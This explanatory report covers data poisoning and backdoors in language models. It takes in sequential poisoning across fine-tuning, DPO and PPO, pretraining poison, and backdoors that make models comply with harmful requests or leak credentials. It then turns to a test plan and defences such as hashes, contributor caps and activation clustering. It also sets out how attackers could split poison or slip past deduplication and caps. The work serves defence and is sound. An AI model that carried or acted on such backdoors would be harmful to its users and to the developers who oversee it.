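Because a language model trains in stages, two attackers can poison the same model through different datasets. One might write fine-tuning examples, and the other might judge pairs of answers months later. A developer who tests each dataset with all the others clean won't measure the combined effect of the two attacks. In June 2026, researchers called poisoning at multiple stages "sequential data poisoning" and reported that single-stage tests badly underestimate the risk. Their experiments support that claim much more strongly for attackers who share a trigger than for those who don't.

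### What each stage optimises

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the usual penalty, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the good answer $y$ for a prompt $x$. In preference training, each prompt has a better answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from these pairs directly by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

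Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model lowers this penalty by favouring the better answer more strongly than the frozen copy does. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the copy.

In the older method, the developer first trains a separate reward model to give better answers higher scores. The language model then writes its own answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. Someone who poisons the preference pairs can change the scores, but can't supply the answers that the language model learns from.

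The team tried both methods on models of 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families. The backdoor was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. The poisoned preference data consisted of triggered prompts with the better and worse answers swapped. The attack success rate counts any response that agrees to the request, however little harmful detail it contains, so the team also scored the responses with a clean reward model.

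### Fine-tuning followed by DPO

Before preference training, poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in the fine-tuning data was enough to raise the attack success rate above 90%. DPO on clean data then reduced the rate to zero, even when the team had poisoned 4% of the refusal examples. The table gives the final results for Qwen 1.7B, with approximate poison counts beside the percentages.

| Fine-tuning poison | Preference poison | Sum of the percentages | Approximate poison count | Attack success after DPO |
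|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | Up to 4% | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% | 638 | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 22 + 425 = 447 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 90 + 213 = 303 | 60.8% |

The percentages in the second and third rows refer to datasets of very different sizes. The fine-tuning figure is a share of about 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% is about 22 examples. The team nevertheless treats the two rows as equal budgets and concludes that an attacker does better by splitting the poison between stages.

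The preference pairs come from a public Anthropic dataset. *CLHA* (2024), which uses the same data, lists 42,537 training pairs in the harmlessness part. Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) also poisoned that part, and its count of 4,253 pairs at 10% implies the same size. If the sequential experiments used all of it, 1% is about 425 pairs. The sequential experiments also capped sequences at 512 tokens. If that meant removing longer pairs, as *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) did, 35,908 pairs would remain and 1% would be about 359. In either case, one percentage point of preference poison is eight or nine times as many examples as one point of fine-tuning poison.

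The split attack looks even more efficient when measured in counts rather than percentages, because it used about 190 fewer poisoned examples than the DPO-only attack and did slightly better. The last row is also no longer puzzling, because the 2% plus 0.5% budget, which the team describes as larger, contains about 144 fewer examples than the successful split and only half as many preference pairs.

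The comparison with fine-tuning poison alone is less fair. The largest such attack had about 180 examples, and matching the 638 of the DPO-only attack would have meant poisoning 14% of the refusal examples. A backdoor that strong might have survived clean DPO. (Counts aren't a perfect common measure either, since an attacker must write a fine-tuning example but can poison a preference pair by choosing the wrong answer.)

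The claim that each attacker looks negligible alone is also wrong, since only the fine-tuning attacker does. A developer who tested the 1.5% preference attack by itself would have found a backdoor that worked in 232 of 250 trials. To find out what the fine-tuning attacker adds, the developer should compare 1% preference poison alone with the same preference poison plus 0.5% in fine-tuning, over several random seeds. The comparison at 1.5% can't isolate this effect because it changes the amount of poison in both stages at once.

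### Fine-tuning followed by PPO

The case for testing stages together is stronger with PPO. Neither fine-tuning poison nor reward-model poison produced a working backdoor alone, but the combination mostly succeeded in the larger models. In Llama 8B, with 5% of the preference data poisoned, 0.5% fine-tuning poison was enough to make triggered responses clearly more harmful than ordinary ones. The attack failed completely in Qwen 1.7B, even with 2% fine-tuning poison and 10% preference poison.

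A standard result about this kind of training suggests why the two kinds of poison need each other. Suppose that, on triggered prompts, the reward model scores compliance $\Delta r$ points above refusal. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, then

$$\text{odds of compliance after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.3$, the team's setting for PPO, and a hypothetical gap of 3 points, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the fine-tuned model would comply once in a million attempts, the final rate is only about 2%. If fine-tuning poison has raised the starting rate to 1 in 100, the final rate is above 99%. With a clean reward model that scores compliance 3 points below refusal, a backdoor's success rate would fall from 90% to about 0.04%.

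These calculations are illustrative, but they show the same pattern as the experiments. A reward-model attacker working alone would probably do even worse under real PPO, because the model can't learn from an answer it almost never writes.

The team calls the effects of the two poisons "additive" under DPO and "complementary" under PPO. DPO and PPO have the same theoretical optimum, so in this simple account the difference comes partly from the scale used to measure the effects. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum of two contributions, and the success rate stays near zero until the sum is large enough. The team also adjusted all of the model's parameters in DPO but only a small added set in PPO, which may account for some of the gap.

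Rando and Tramèr report that about 5% preference poison was enough to carry a backdoor through PPO in Llama 2 models of up to 13 billion parameters. They also put the same poisoned data into the supervised fine-tuning stage "out of simplicity", so their main experiments attacked two stages with one trigger. They add that the attack works when the fine-tuning data is clean. If so, reward-model poison can sometimes succeed alone, and a developer shouldn't assume it will fail just because it failed in the newer experiments.

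They do agree that poisoning the reward model is much easier than poisoning the finished language model. With 0.5% poison, the reward model's accuracy at picking the less harmful answer fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Testing only the reward model would therefore flag poisoning when the finished model is still safe. Testing a language model trained with clean fine-tuning data could also miss an attack that needs both stages.

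### When the attackers have separate triggers

All the strong combined results above use the same trigger at both stages, so they apply to one attacker with two entry points or to attackers who cooperate closely. Aligned attackers would get the same benefit only if their triggers happened to match.

The team also tested two attackers with separate triggers on Llama, poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the DPO data. The clean reward model gave ordinary responses an average score of 1.14. The fine-tuning trigger lowered the average to 0.44, and the DPO trigger to −5.23. When a prompt contained both triggers, the scores were close to those for the DPO trigger alone. With PPO and 3% of the preference data poisoned, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect, and the preference-data trigger had almost none.

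Testing one stage at a time would have given roughly the right answer here. It would have flagged only the DPO attacker, and the combined run gave little reason to change that conclusion. The team's name for its main finding, "single-attacker illusion", therefore overstates what happens when independent attackers work at different stages.

The DPO attacker poisoned the later stage but also had far more poison. By the estimates above, it had about 425 poisoned pairs, while the fine-tuning attacker had about 45 examples. The result therefore doesn't show that later poison always prevails, although it did when image classifiers learned their backdoors one after another. A fair test of order would give both attackers equal counts and then repeat the run with ten times as much poison at the earlier stage.

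### A clean stage in the middle

The team's last experiment ran fine-tuning, DPO and PPO in order, with 5% of the reward model's data poisoned. When the fine-tuning data was also poisoned but the DPO data was clean, DPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model didn't restore it. The backdoor lasted better when it was planted during DPO or at all three stages. Results for Llama and Qwen 8B followed the same pattern.

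This fits poorly with the team's statement that preference training had "merely deactivated" the fine-tuning backdoor. In the two-stage PPO pipeline, the backdoor reached the poisoned stage at full strength, with no clean training in between, so the poisoned reward model may simply have failed to remove it. After a clean stage, the same kind of poison couldn't restore the backdoor. This suggests that a developer gains something by placing a stage with well-controlled data between two stages whose data outsiders can contribute to, though one failed revival doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone.

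### Poison that starts in pretraining

The effect of pretraining poison has to survive every later training stage. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, measured how often it does. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO, both with clean data. They tested four attacks, but only one per model.

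| Aim of the attack | Trigger? | Result after clean fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered responses were gibberish |
| Repeat private text from the prompt | Yes | Survived, and worked better in larger models |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in harmful responses |
| Favour a product or a false fact | No | Models leaned towards the attacker's choice |

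The gibberish attack still worked when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, or about a million of the 100 billion. The attack on safety behaviour failed even at 0.1%, presumably because later safety training teaches the opposite behaviour, while ordinary fine-tuning data is unlikely to mention gibberish or compare printers. Zhang and colleagues drew the harmful prompts for their poison from the same public dataset that they used for safety training, which may have made the training unusually effective against that attack.

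Even there, the trigger still had an effect. The 7-billion-parameter model often answered triggered prompts with incoherent text. An auditor who looked only at the attack success rate would have missed this.

Hu and colleagues, whose agents ran an attacker's script, measured the attack's success rate after each clean training stage. The rate was low immediately after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which it would receive requests. It rose once fine-tuning taught the model that format. For the more effective trigger in the largest model, the rate was already 92.0% after fine-tuning, again with 32 attempts per prompt, and it barely changed in the two later stages. A developer who had tested the pretrained model and found little would have been falsely reassured.

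The final success rate also depended on the form of the poison. It was 92.7% with documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, but only 3.2% with imitation conversations. A test that planted only conversations would have missed most of the risk.

*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes a related danger, in which an attacker can alter a model so that it looks safe on release and turns harmful only after another developer fine-tunes it on benign data. The fine-tuning itself activates the behaviour, so the prompt needs no trigger.

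### How much clean training removes

Clean training often weakens a backdoor, but the results vary so much that a developer can't assume any particular reduction. In a test by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 100 clean examples sharply reduced a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo without eliminating it. But in *Malice in Agentland* (2025), attack success stayed above 90% on one set of agent tasks and at 100% on another after training on thousands of clean examples. Those backdoors came from datasets that were 50% and 25% poison, far more than most outside contributors could supply.

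In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of two clean training stages on a backdoor. They planted a backdoor that made programming agents send out a file of credentials, then applied supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

| Model size | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After clean reinforcement learning |
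|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all of the effect came from fine-tuning. In another test of the largest model, with the trigger near the start of the task, the attack's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the rise is only six prompts and may be noise. Still, nothing in the results suggests that reinforcement learning on useful tasks will remove the behavior learned in fine-tuning.

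Zhan and colleagues also found that stronger backdoors survived fine-tuning better. They measured strength by the probability the model assigned to the attacker's output, which can keep rising after attack success has reached 100%. Two backdoors with 100% attack success at an early training stage may therefore have very different chances of surviving later stages.

An attacker can also poison the practice tasks. The sequential-poisoning team considers this kind of reinforcement learning essentially immune to poisoned preferences, because it uses no preference data. But Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of roughly 8,000 to 13,000. The rate of harmful responses to triggered prompts rose from 9–25%, depending on the model, to 60–76%. A developer who takes practice tasks from outside should treat them as another stage to test.

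### A test plan for three stages

Suppose the developer's three stages are pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The sequential-poisoning team left the combination of pretraining poison with later poison to future work, so the developer can't rely on their results for this case. In the plan below, the developer poisons every combination of stages, once with the same trigger throughout and once with a different trigger at each stage.

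| Stages with poison | Combinations | Trigger arrangements | Finished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None | 1 |
| One | 3 | One trigger | 3 |
| Two | 3 | Shared or separate | 6 |
| Three | 1 | Shared or separate | 2 |
| Total | | | 12 |

For $n$ stages, the number of finished models is $2^{n+1} - n - 1$, so adding a fourth stage raises it from 12 to 27. The three-stage plan leaves out cases in which two attackers share a trigger and the third uses another. Including them would add three models, for a total of 15. Using three random seeds would increase the original 12 models to 36.

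Training these models takes less compute than training each one from scratch, because many of them share the same early training. For one seed, the developer needs two pretraining runs (one clean and one poisoned), five fine-tuning runs and 12 DPO runs. Two of the fine-tuning runs start from the clean pretrained model, one using clean data and the other poisoned data. The other three start from the poisoned pretrained model and use clean data, data poisoned with the same trigger, and data poisoned with a new trigger.

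Developers who can't afford a second pretraining run could insert the poison while continuing to train an existing model, but adding it so late will probably exaggerate its effect.

**The poison count** at each stage should match what one contributor could supply there and stay the same whether or not other stages are poisoned. In the invented inventory, that would be 500 fine-tuning examples and 200 preference pairs, or far more pairs if the vendor won't disclose how many labellers it uses. Two attackers then bring more poison than one, as they would in reality. Testing whether an attacker gains by splitting a fixed amount of poison across stages requires extra runs that put the whole amount into a single stage.

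**The planted behaviours** should be harmless, such as ending an answer with an innocuous word. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant benign backdoors of this kind in large pretraining runs, at different poisoning rates, to learn which ones last. Two behaviours are worth planting, one that the clean preference data discourages and one that it doesn't cover, because the experiments above suggest that they may fare very differently. Using both doubles the number of poisoned models. The developer should also swap the two stages' triggers from one seed to the next, in case one trigger is easier to learn.

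The developer should judge the model by tests run after the final training stage. These should try each trigger alone, all the triggers together and no trigger, and record success for a single attempt and for repeated attempts. Results from earlier stages can help explain the final result, but a low success rate at an earlier stage does not justify stopping the run. If a shared trigger works when two stages are poisoned but not when only one of them is, the single-stage tests have understated the risk from cooperating attackers. For independent attackers, who use separate triggers, the developer should compare each trigger's success rate when both stages are poisoned with its rate when only its own stage is.

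The test model should be as close as possible in size to the one the developer will release. Qwen 1.7B would have passed every PPO test in the June experiments, while the 8-billion-parameter models failed when the attackers worked together.

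## Verifying sources and limiting what each can add

A developer can limit the harm from hostile contributors before anyone reads their examples. Some controls confirm that data has not changed since the review, and others restrict how much one party can supply. Attackers who are all real people and work together get past most of these controls.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single letter or pixel produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first. The developer hashes each file after reviewing it, stores the hashes where people who can edit the data can't access them, and hashes the files again just before training. For a dataset made of links to pictures, the publisher supplies the hashes, and whoever downloads the pictures discards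 any that don't match.

The number of attackers makes no difference to this control. If a dozen people each bought a lapsed domain and replaced its pictures, all of them would fail, whether or not they coordinated.

Computing the hashes takes almost no compute, but requiring an exact match also discards clean data. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 pictures from a dataset of 3.3 million images and downloaded the same links again in 2023. About 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched. Website owners resize, crop and re-encode pictures for ordinary reasons, so a developer who enforced the hashes would lose 62% of the pictures still online. A perceptual hash, which gives similar results for pictures that look alike, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that still passes the check.

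Hashes also do nothing if nobody checks them. When Carlini and colleagues began contacting maintainers, only two of the datasets they had studied came with hashes. For each of the two, only one of the six most popular download scripts could verify them. A developer who never sees a mismatch may be using a script that doesn't check hashes, and can test this by altering a file on purpose.

A hash can't reveal poison that was already in the file when the publisher computed the hash. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and seven other national agencies make this point in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, their supply-chain guidance from March 2026. In the invented inventory, the fine-tuning set is already frozen, so hashes matter more for the preference pairs, which the vendors may correct until training begins. A mismatch would show that a file had changed, but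 someone would still have to compare the two versions and review every altered pair.

### Delayed and randomised snapshots

If a vandal edits an encyclopedia article just before the publisher copies it, the hash will match the vandalised version. Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed two changes to how Wikipedia makes its snapshots.

One way to protect a Wikipedia snapshot is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't predict when a particular article will be copied. If editors remove a bad edit after $\Delta$ hours and the copying takes $T$ hours, the chance that the snapshot includes the edit is roughly $\Delta/T$. Carlini and colleagues estimate that $\Delta$ averages 2.5 hours for English Wikipedia, so copying over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles.

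That leaves about 10%, so random order would cut the attacker's success from about a third, by a rougher calculation in the same paper. That calculation assumes an attacker could place an edit within about an hour of the copying, and 32% of the edits that editors reversed had lasted longer than an hour. The paper's 6.5% estimate for well-timed edits under the existing schedule is lower than 10% because it was deliberately cautious.

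The calculation assumes that nobody restores the edit after an editor removes it. Ten cooperating people, or one person with ten Sybil accounts, could keep restoring it. If each version lasted 2.5 hours, ten versions would keep the article poisoned for the whole day, although editors would probably lock the page long before the tenth attempt. Independent attackers working on different articles don't prolong one another's edits.

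The other proposal works better against a group. The publisher takes a snapshot of an article, waits, and then applies only the corrections that trusted moderators make during the wait. Attackers gain nothing by restoring a reversed edit on the live page, because outsiders' later changes never enter the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimate that lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors reverse in time from 50% to 90%. By those figures, an attacker who wanted 250 edits to survive would have to make 2,500 instead of 500. But the estimate is based only on edits that somebody eventually reversed, so it leaves out vandalism that nobody noticed.

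The hold delays each snapshot by a day and takes moderators' time. It protects quiet articles and small-language editions less well, and it misses edits that look correct to a human reader but affect a model. A developer who can't change Wikipedia's procedure could use an older snapshot and delete text from edits that have since been reversed. If editors later reverse many edits in snapshots that the publisher had already held for a day, the hold was too short.

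### Signed records of origin

A provenance record shows who supplied each example and who changed it afterwards. People sign their entries digitally, with a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet by the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a strict version in which the developer keeps the data in a database that people can add to but not rewrite. Whoever revises an item signs the revision, and even a cropped picture becomes a new entry. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the whole database.

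Keeping a record that nobody is supposed to alter takes storage and careful key management. It also takes some compromise over deletion, since a developer will sometimes have to remove old material from the record.

A signature identifies the signer but doesn't show that the content is safe. A hostile freelancer can sign 250 poisoned examples with a valid key. In the invented inventory, signed records would help most with the vendors. If every labeller signed the pairs they labelled and staff signed every edit they made, the developer could see that one employee had changed 3,000 pairs after the quality check. The developer could also stop treating a vendor as a single contributor with 20,000 pairs. The signs of trouble are missing signatures, keys the vendor can't match to a named person, and large batches of late edits.

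A dataset's publisher might also be hostile or hacked, and send different customers different versions, each with a valid signature. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of the links, captions and hashes, modelled on the logs used to detect fraudulent website certificates. Customers could then check that they had all received the same dataset.

Such records are hard to obtain from other companies. The joint guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partners tells organisations to require an "AI bill of materials", a list of everything that went into a system. But *Datasig* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that the tools for making these lists can't reliably track and verify training data. The firm was introducing its own tool for fingerprinting datasets, so this is a vendor's opinion, not a survey of how well developers keep records. A buyer can at least check whether the list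 gives a hash for each dataset, because a name such as "Wikipedia" doesn't identify a version.

### Near-duplicates and the problem of counting copies

To remove near-duplicates, a program cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words, compares documents by the runs they share, and keeps one from each group of close matches. If an attacker posts the same poisoned page 250 times, one copy remains. The result is the same whether one person, 50 Sybil accounts or 50 cooperating people posted the copies, so this is one of the few inexpensive controls that work against real people acting together.

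Removing duplicates fails when attackers vary their text. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an attack on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. Attackers uploaded similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which caused the service to misclassify that family. Simple text matching also misses translations, so it would not connect the versions of one story that the Pravda network publishes in several languages. Independent attackers write different texts for different purposes, so removing one attacker's copies has no effect on another's.

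Removing near-duplicates takes computing time and also discards legitimate text that happens to repeat, such as licences, quotations and standard replies to common questions. A looser definition of "near-duplicate" catches more disguised copies but removes more legitimate text. If many of the remaining documents share a rare phrase, the attackers may have varied everything except the trigger.

Web crawls have no curator and no original version to compare against, so NSA and its partners instead suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites. But the Pravda network already runs a large number of sites, and many unrelated websites carry Chinese state media texts. A rule that rewards repetition would favour such publishers. The developer should therefore count the independent owners behind a claim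 before discarding the copies, although finding out who owns a website can take a lot of work.

### Identity checks

Identity checks range from asking for an email address, which is free, to requiring a payment account, an official document, a video interview or a meeting in person. Each stricter check makes a false identity more expensive, but it also costs the developer more, raises privacy concerns and excludes honest people who lack suitable documents or don't want to show them.

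Even strict checks let some false identities through. NIST reports that ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US states used to check unemployment claimants, detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. Later, according to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wearing different wigs got fake driver's licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Training data may attract fewer fraudsters than unemployment benefits, but the case shows that one person can pass a fairly strict check repeatedly.

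The identity check can't stop five real people who have agreed to use the same trigger, because each of them is who they claim to be. It also misses people who pass honestly and later sell or lend their accounts. Accounts that share a bank account, a device or working hours may belong to one person, but a family or an office can produce the same pattern, so the developer should investigate before excluding anyone. Software can also look for accounts whose data changes the model in similar ways, but only once training has begun.

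### A cap on each contributor

If a backdoor needs $N$ poisoned examples and each contributor may add at most $c$, the attacker needs at least $\lceil N/c \rceil$ identities. The table applies this bound to the invented inventory's 200 accounts, which each supply 500 fine-tuning examples.

| Cap per account | Identities needed for 250 examples | Identities needed for 1,000 examples | Data left from the current 200 accounts | Accounts needed for 100,000 examples |
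|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2 | 100,000 | 200 |
| 100 | 3 | 10 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 5 | 20 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 25 | 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Cutting the cap from 500 to 50 raises the number of identities an attacker needs from one to five, but the developer must then either lose 90% of the data or recruit 1,800 more people. In a real dataset, where some people contribute far more than others, the cap would mainly restrict the most productive contributors, who may also be the best.

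Whether five identities are an obstacle depends on what they cost. If each costs $p$ to obtain and earns $w$ in wages, the attacker's bill is

$$\lceil N/c \rceil \times (p - w)$$

Suppose a developer pays $1 per example and accepts at most 50 examples from each account, and an extra email address and payment account together cost $5. An attacker with five accounts spends $25 and earns $250. If a stricter check raised the price of a false identity to $200, the same attack would lose $750. These prices are invented, but a cap alone gives a Sybil attacker no financial reason to stop when each account earns more than a false identity costs.

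The next table shows how the cap and the identity check work together when a backdoor needs 250 examples. It assumes that the check never fails and that each independent attacker has a different trigger.

| Controls | One person, one account | One person, five accounts | Five cooperating people | Ten independent people, one account each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Works | Works | Works | All ten work |
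| Cap of 50 | Fails | Works | Works | All ten fail |
| Identity check | Works | Works, using only one account | Works | All ten work |
| Both | Fails | Fails | Works | All ten fail |

The cap stops independent attackers because none of them can reach 250 alone, and the identity check prevents them from getting around it by opening more accounts. The cooperating group still succeeds, and so might five aligned attackers whose texts all contain the same product name.

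Recruiting more people to replace the lost data also brings in more attackers. Suppose 5 of the current 200 accounts (2.5%) are hostile and each can supply 500 poisoned examples, for a total of 2,500. If the developer expands to 2,000 accounts from the same population and caps each at 50 examples, about 50 accounts will be hostile, and they can still supply 2,500 in total. That is ten times as many as they need if they cooperate, though if they work independently with separate triggers, each will have only 50 examples and all of them will fail.

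Keeping the original 200 accounts and accepting a smaller dataset reduces the poison count to 250, but the five hostile accounts still supply 2.5% of the data. The lower count helps against a rare trigger, but much less against a common one or against vandals trying to lower the model's general accuracy.

How the developer applies the cap also matters. If attackers know that the limit is 50, each can submit exactly 50 poisoned examples. If the developer instead accepts 500 examples from each account and keeps 50 at random, an attacker who hides 100 poisoned examples among 400 clean ones gets only about ten into the dataset. Five such attackers would get about 50 in. To reach 250, they would have to submit only poisoned examples, which are much harder to hide from a reviewer. The drawback is that the developer pays for ten times as much data as it uses.

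The right cap also depends on how many poisoned examples an attack needs, which the developer doesn't know. To keep $k$ people below a threshold of $N$ examples, the developer can set the cap no higher than $(N-1)/k$, rounded down. For five people and a threshold of 250, that is 49. But GPT-3.5-turbo learned its German backdoor from between 50 and 90 examples. With a threshold of 90, the cap would have to be 17, which would leave only 3,400 of the 100,000 examples from the current accounts. A developer who wants protection against groups of five will probably do better to combine a looser cap with other defences.

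A cap on each vendor is useless for the preference data. A vendor would need only 1.25% of its 20,000 pairs to supply 250 poisoned ones, and a limit low enough to prevent that would leave the developer with fewer than 500 pairs from both vendors. The cap has to apply to individual labellers, so each vendor must at least give every labeller a fixed code. With 100 labellers at each vendor and a limit of 50 pairs each, the developer would keep 10,000 of the 40,000 pairs. The limit should also count each person's work across both datasets, because someone who writes fine-tuning examples and also judges preference pairs could use the same trigger in both. The developer and both vendors would need to use the same codes to track this.

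A cap is probably failing if many new accounts appear soon after it takes effect, especially if they stop exactly at the limit and submit similar work. But five people who know one another and write independently may not produce this pattern.

### What official guidance asks for

NSA and its partners give the broadest advice in their 2025 information sheet. They ask developers to use reliable sources, sign and hash their data, record its origin, screen it for anomalies and require certificates from suppliers. A supplier certifies only that the data contains no *known* compromised material, so the certificate offers little protection against a new backdoor. The agencies advise organisations that can't carry out the necessary checks to avoid web-crawled data until there are better ways to establish trust. They also recommend removing duplicates, but to improve the model's general performance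 rather than to defend against poisoning.

The sheet has no separate advice for several attackers and doesn't mention caps on contributors or Sybil accounts. The agencies suggest that slow changes in performance are more likely to be data drift, the ordinary change in a system's inputs over time, and that abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This rule of thumb is less reliable with several attackers, because the damage could build up slowly if they joined independently, one after another, over several months. A backdoor might cause no visible change until someone used the trigger.

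The sheet also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poison if there are few poisoned examples. This can work against a common trigger, but Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data gave almost no protection against a rare one. Their paper came out several months after the sheet, so the agencies could not have taken it into account.

Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists what the March 2026 revision of the joint guidance added, including advice to quarantine and test outside data. The developer stores the data on isolated machines, scans it for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and moves it to internal systems only after it passes. The agencies also tell organisations to identify their suppliers' subcontractors, which would help a developer find the labellers a vendor uses. Their section on training data does not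 distinguish between one attacker and several. Quarantine stops only the poisoned data that the scan detects, so five accounts with 50 well-disguised examples each could pass it separately.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (latest edition March 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks and defences, not a set of instructions. For data from the web, it describes the same hash check as Carlini and colleagues. For targeted poisoning, which it calls "notoriously challenging to defend against", it lists access controls, data cleaning and proof of origin. Its closest discussion of several attackers is on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. That discussion covers one attacker who controls many participants, which resembles the Sybil case, but the chapters on poisoning don't set out how defences should change when the participants are separate people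 with separate aims. NIST is also preparing a cybersecurity profile for AI, which was still a preliminary draft when NIST held a workshop on it in January 2026.

Much of this advice is ordinary data security. Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) concludes that existing practices, such as access controls, monitoring and encryption, could address many of the risks to AI data but are poorly suited to some. Misuse by authorised contributors is an obvious example, since encryption can't stop a labeller from choosing the wrong answer. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, names states, criminals, business rivals and insiders among the plausible attackers. He recommends checking the data's origin and integrity while the dataset is being put together, and assuming that some poison will get through.

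## Screening training examples for several attacks at once

Attackers can pass every identity check, stay under the cap and still share a trigger, so the developer also has to examine the examples they send. Screening means giving each example a suspicion score, removing the most suspicious ones and training on the rest. Poisoned examples often look ordinary until a model has learned from them, so most screening methods first train a throwaway model on the unscreened data and study how it handles each example. Most of these methods were designed for a single attack.

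### Splitting a class into two groups

Activation clustering, introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), uses the activations of a network's last hidden layer, which are numbers that summarise the features detected in a picture. The network classifies both an ordinary photograph of a truck and a photograph of a cat with the attacker's patch as "truck". However, the truck photograph activates the features of trucks, while the cat photograph activates the features of cats and of the patch.

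The developer takes all the examples labelled "truck", compresses their activations to a few dimensions and sorts them into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm for which the number of clusters is chosen in advance. If the class contains poisoned examples, they should be in the smaller cluster.

But k-means returns two clusters whether or not anything is wrong, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the developer needs to know whether the split is real. The usual test is the silhouette score. For each example it is

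$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other examples in its own cluster and $b$ the average distance to those in the other cluster. An average near 1 means that the clusters are well separated. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of purely clean pictures scored as high as sets that contained backdoor samples, or higher. The backdoors in that test were weaknesses that the researchers had discovered in normally trained models, which may be harder to spot than planted ones. The high scores on clean pictures are a problem in either case, because the developer would throw good data away.

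When two attackers choose the same target class, its examples form three groups, but the method still splits them into two. Suppose one attacker adds 500 pictures with a patch and another adds 500 with faint stripes. If the network's representations of the striped pictures are closer to those of ordinary trucks, k-means may put the patched pictures in the small cluster and leave the striped ones with the clean data. The developer would then remove the first backdoor but leave all 500 examples of the second in the training data.

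### Removing outliers along one direction

Spectral signatures, another method from 2018, uses the same activations but ranks the examples along a line. For each class, the developer subtracts the average activation $\bar h$, finds the direction $v$ in which the examples vary most, and gives example $i$ the score

$$\big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The examples with the highest scores are treated as suspect. This works if poison is the main source of variation among the examples. When a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poison that shifts the activations by a vector $d$, it adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert d\rVert^2$ to the variance along $d$, so a large or strong attack turns $v$ towards $d$.

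Suppose two attacks shift the activations equally far but at right angles to each other, one with 500 examples and the other with 250. The first adds about twice as much variance, so $v$ points roughly along its shift and the second attack's examples score close to zero. The developer could repeat the procedure with the next direction, but that direction may reflect ordinary variation, such as some trucks being photographed at night, rather than the second attack.

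Choosing how many examples to remove is a separate problem from ranking them. In the tests described below, Alex and colleagues had the method remove 15% of the data. If three attacks each add 500 pictures to a class with 5,000 clean ones, 15% of the class is 975 pictures, so at least 525 of the 1,500 poisoned pictures would remain even if the ranking were perfect.

### Removing examples learned unusually fast

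A network often learns to recognize a trigger patch before it learns to recognize a truck, because the patch is simpler. In Anti-Backdoor Learning, the developer therefore trains the network for a few epochs and treats the examples with the lowest loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) as poisoned. In the original version, the developer marks about 1% of the data this way and then trains the model to get those examples wrong, so that it unlearns the trigger.

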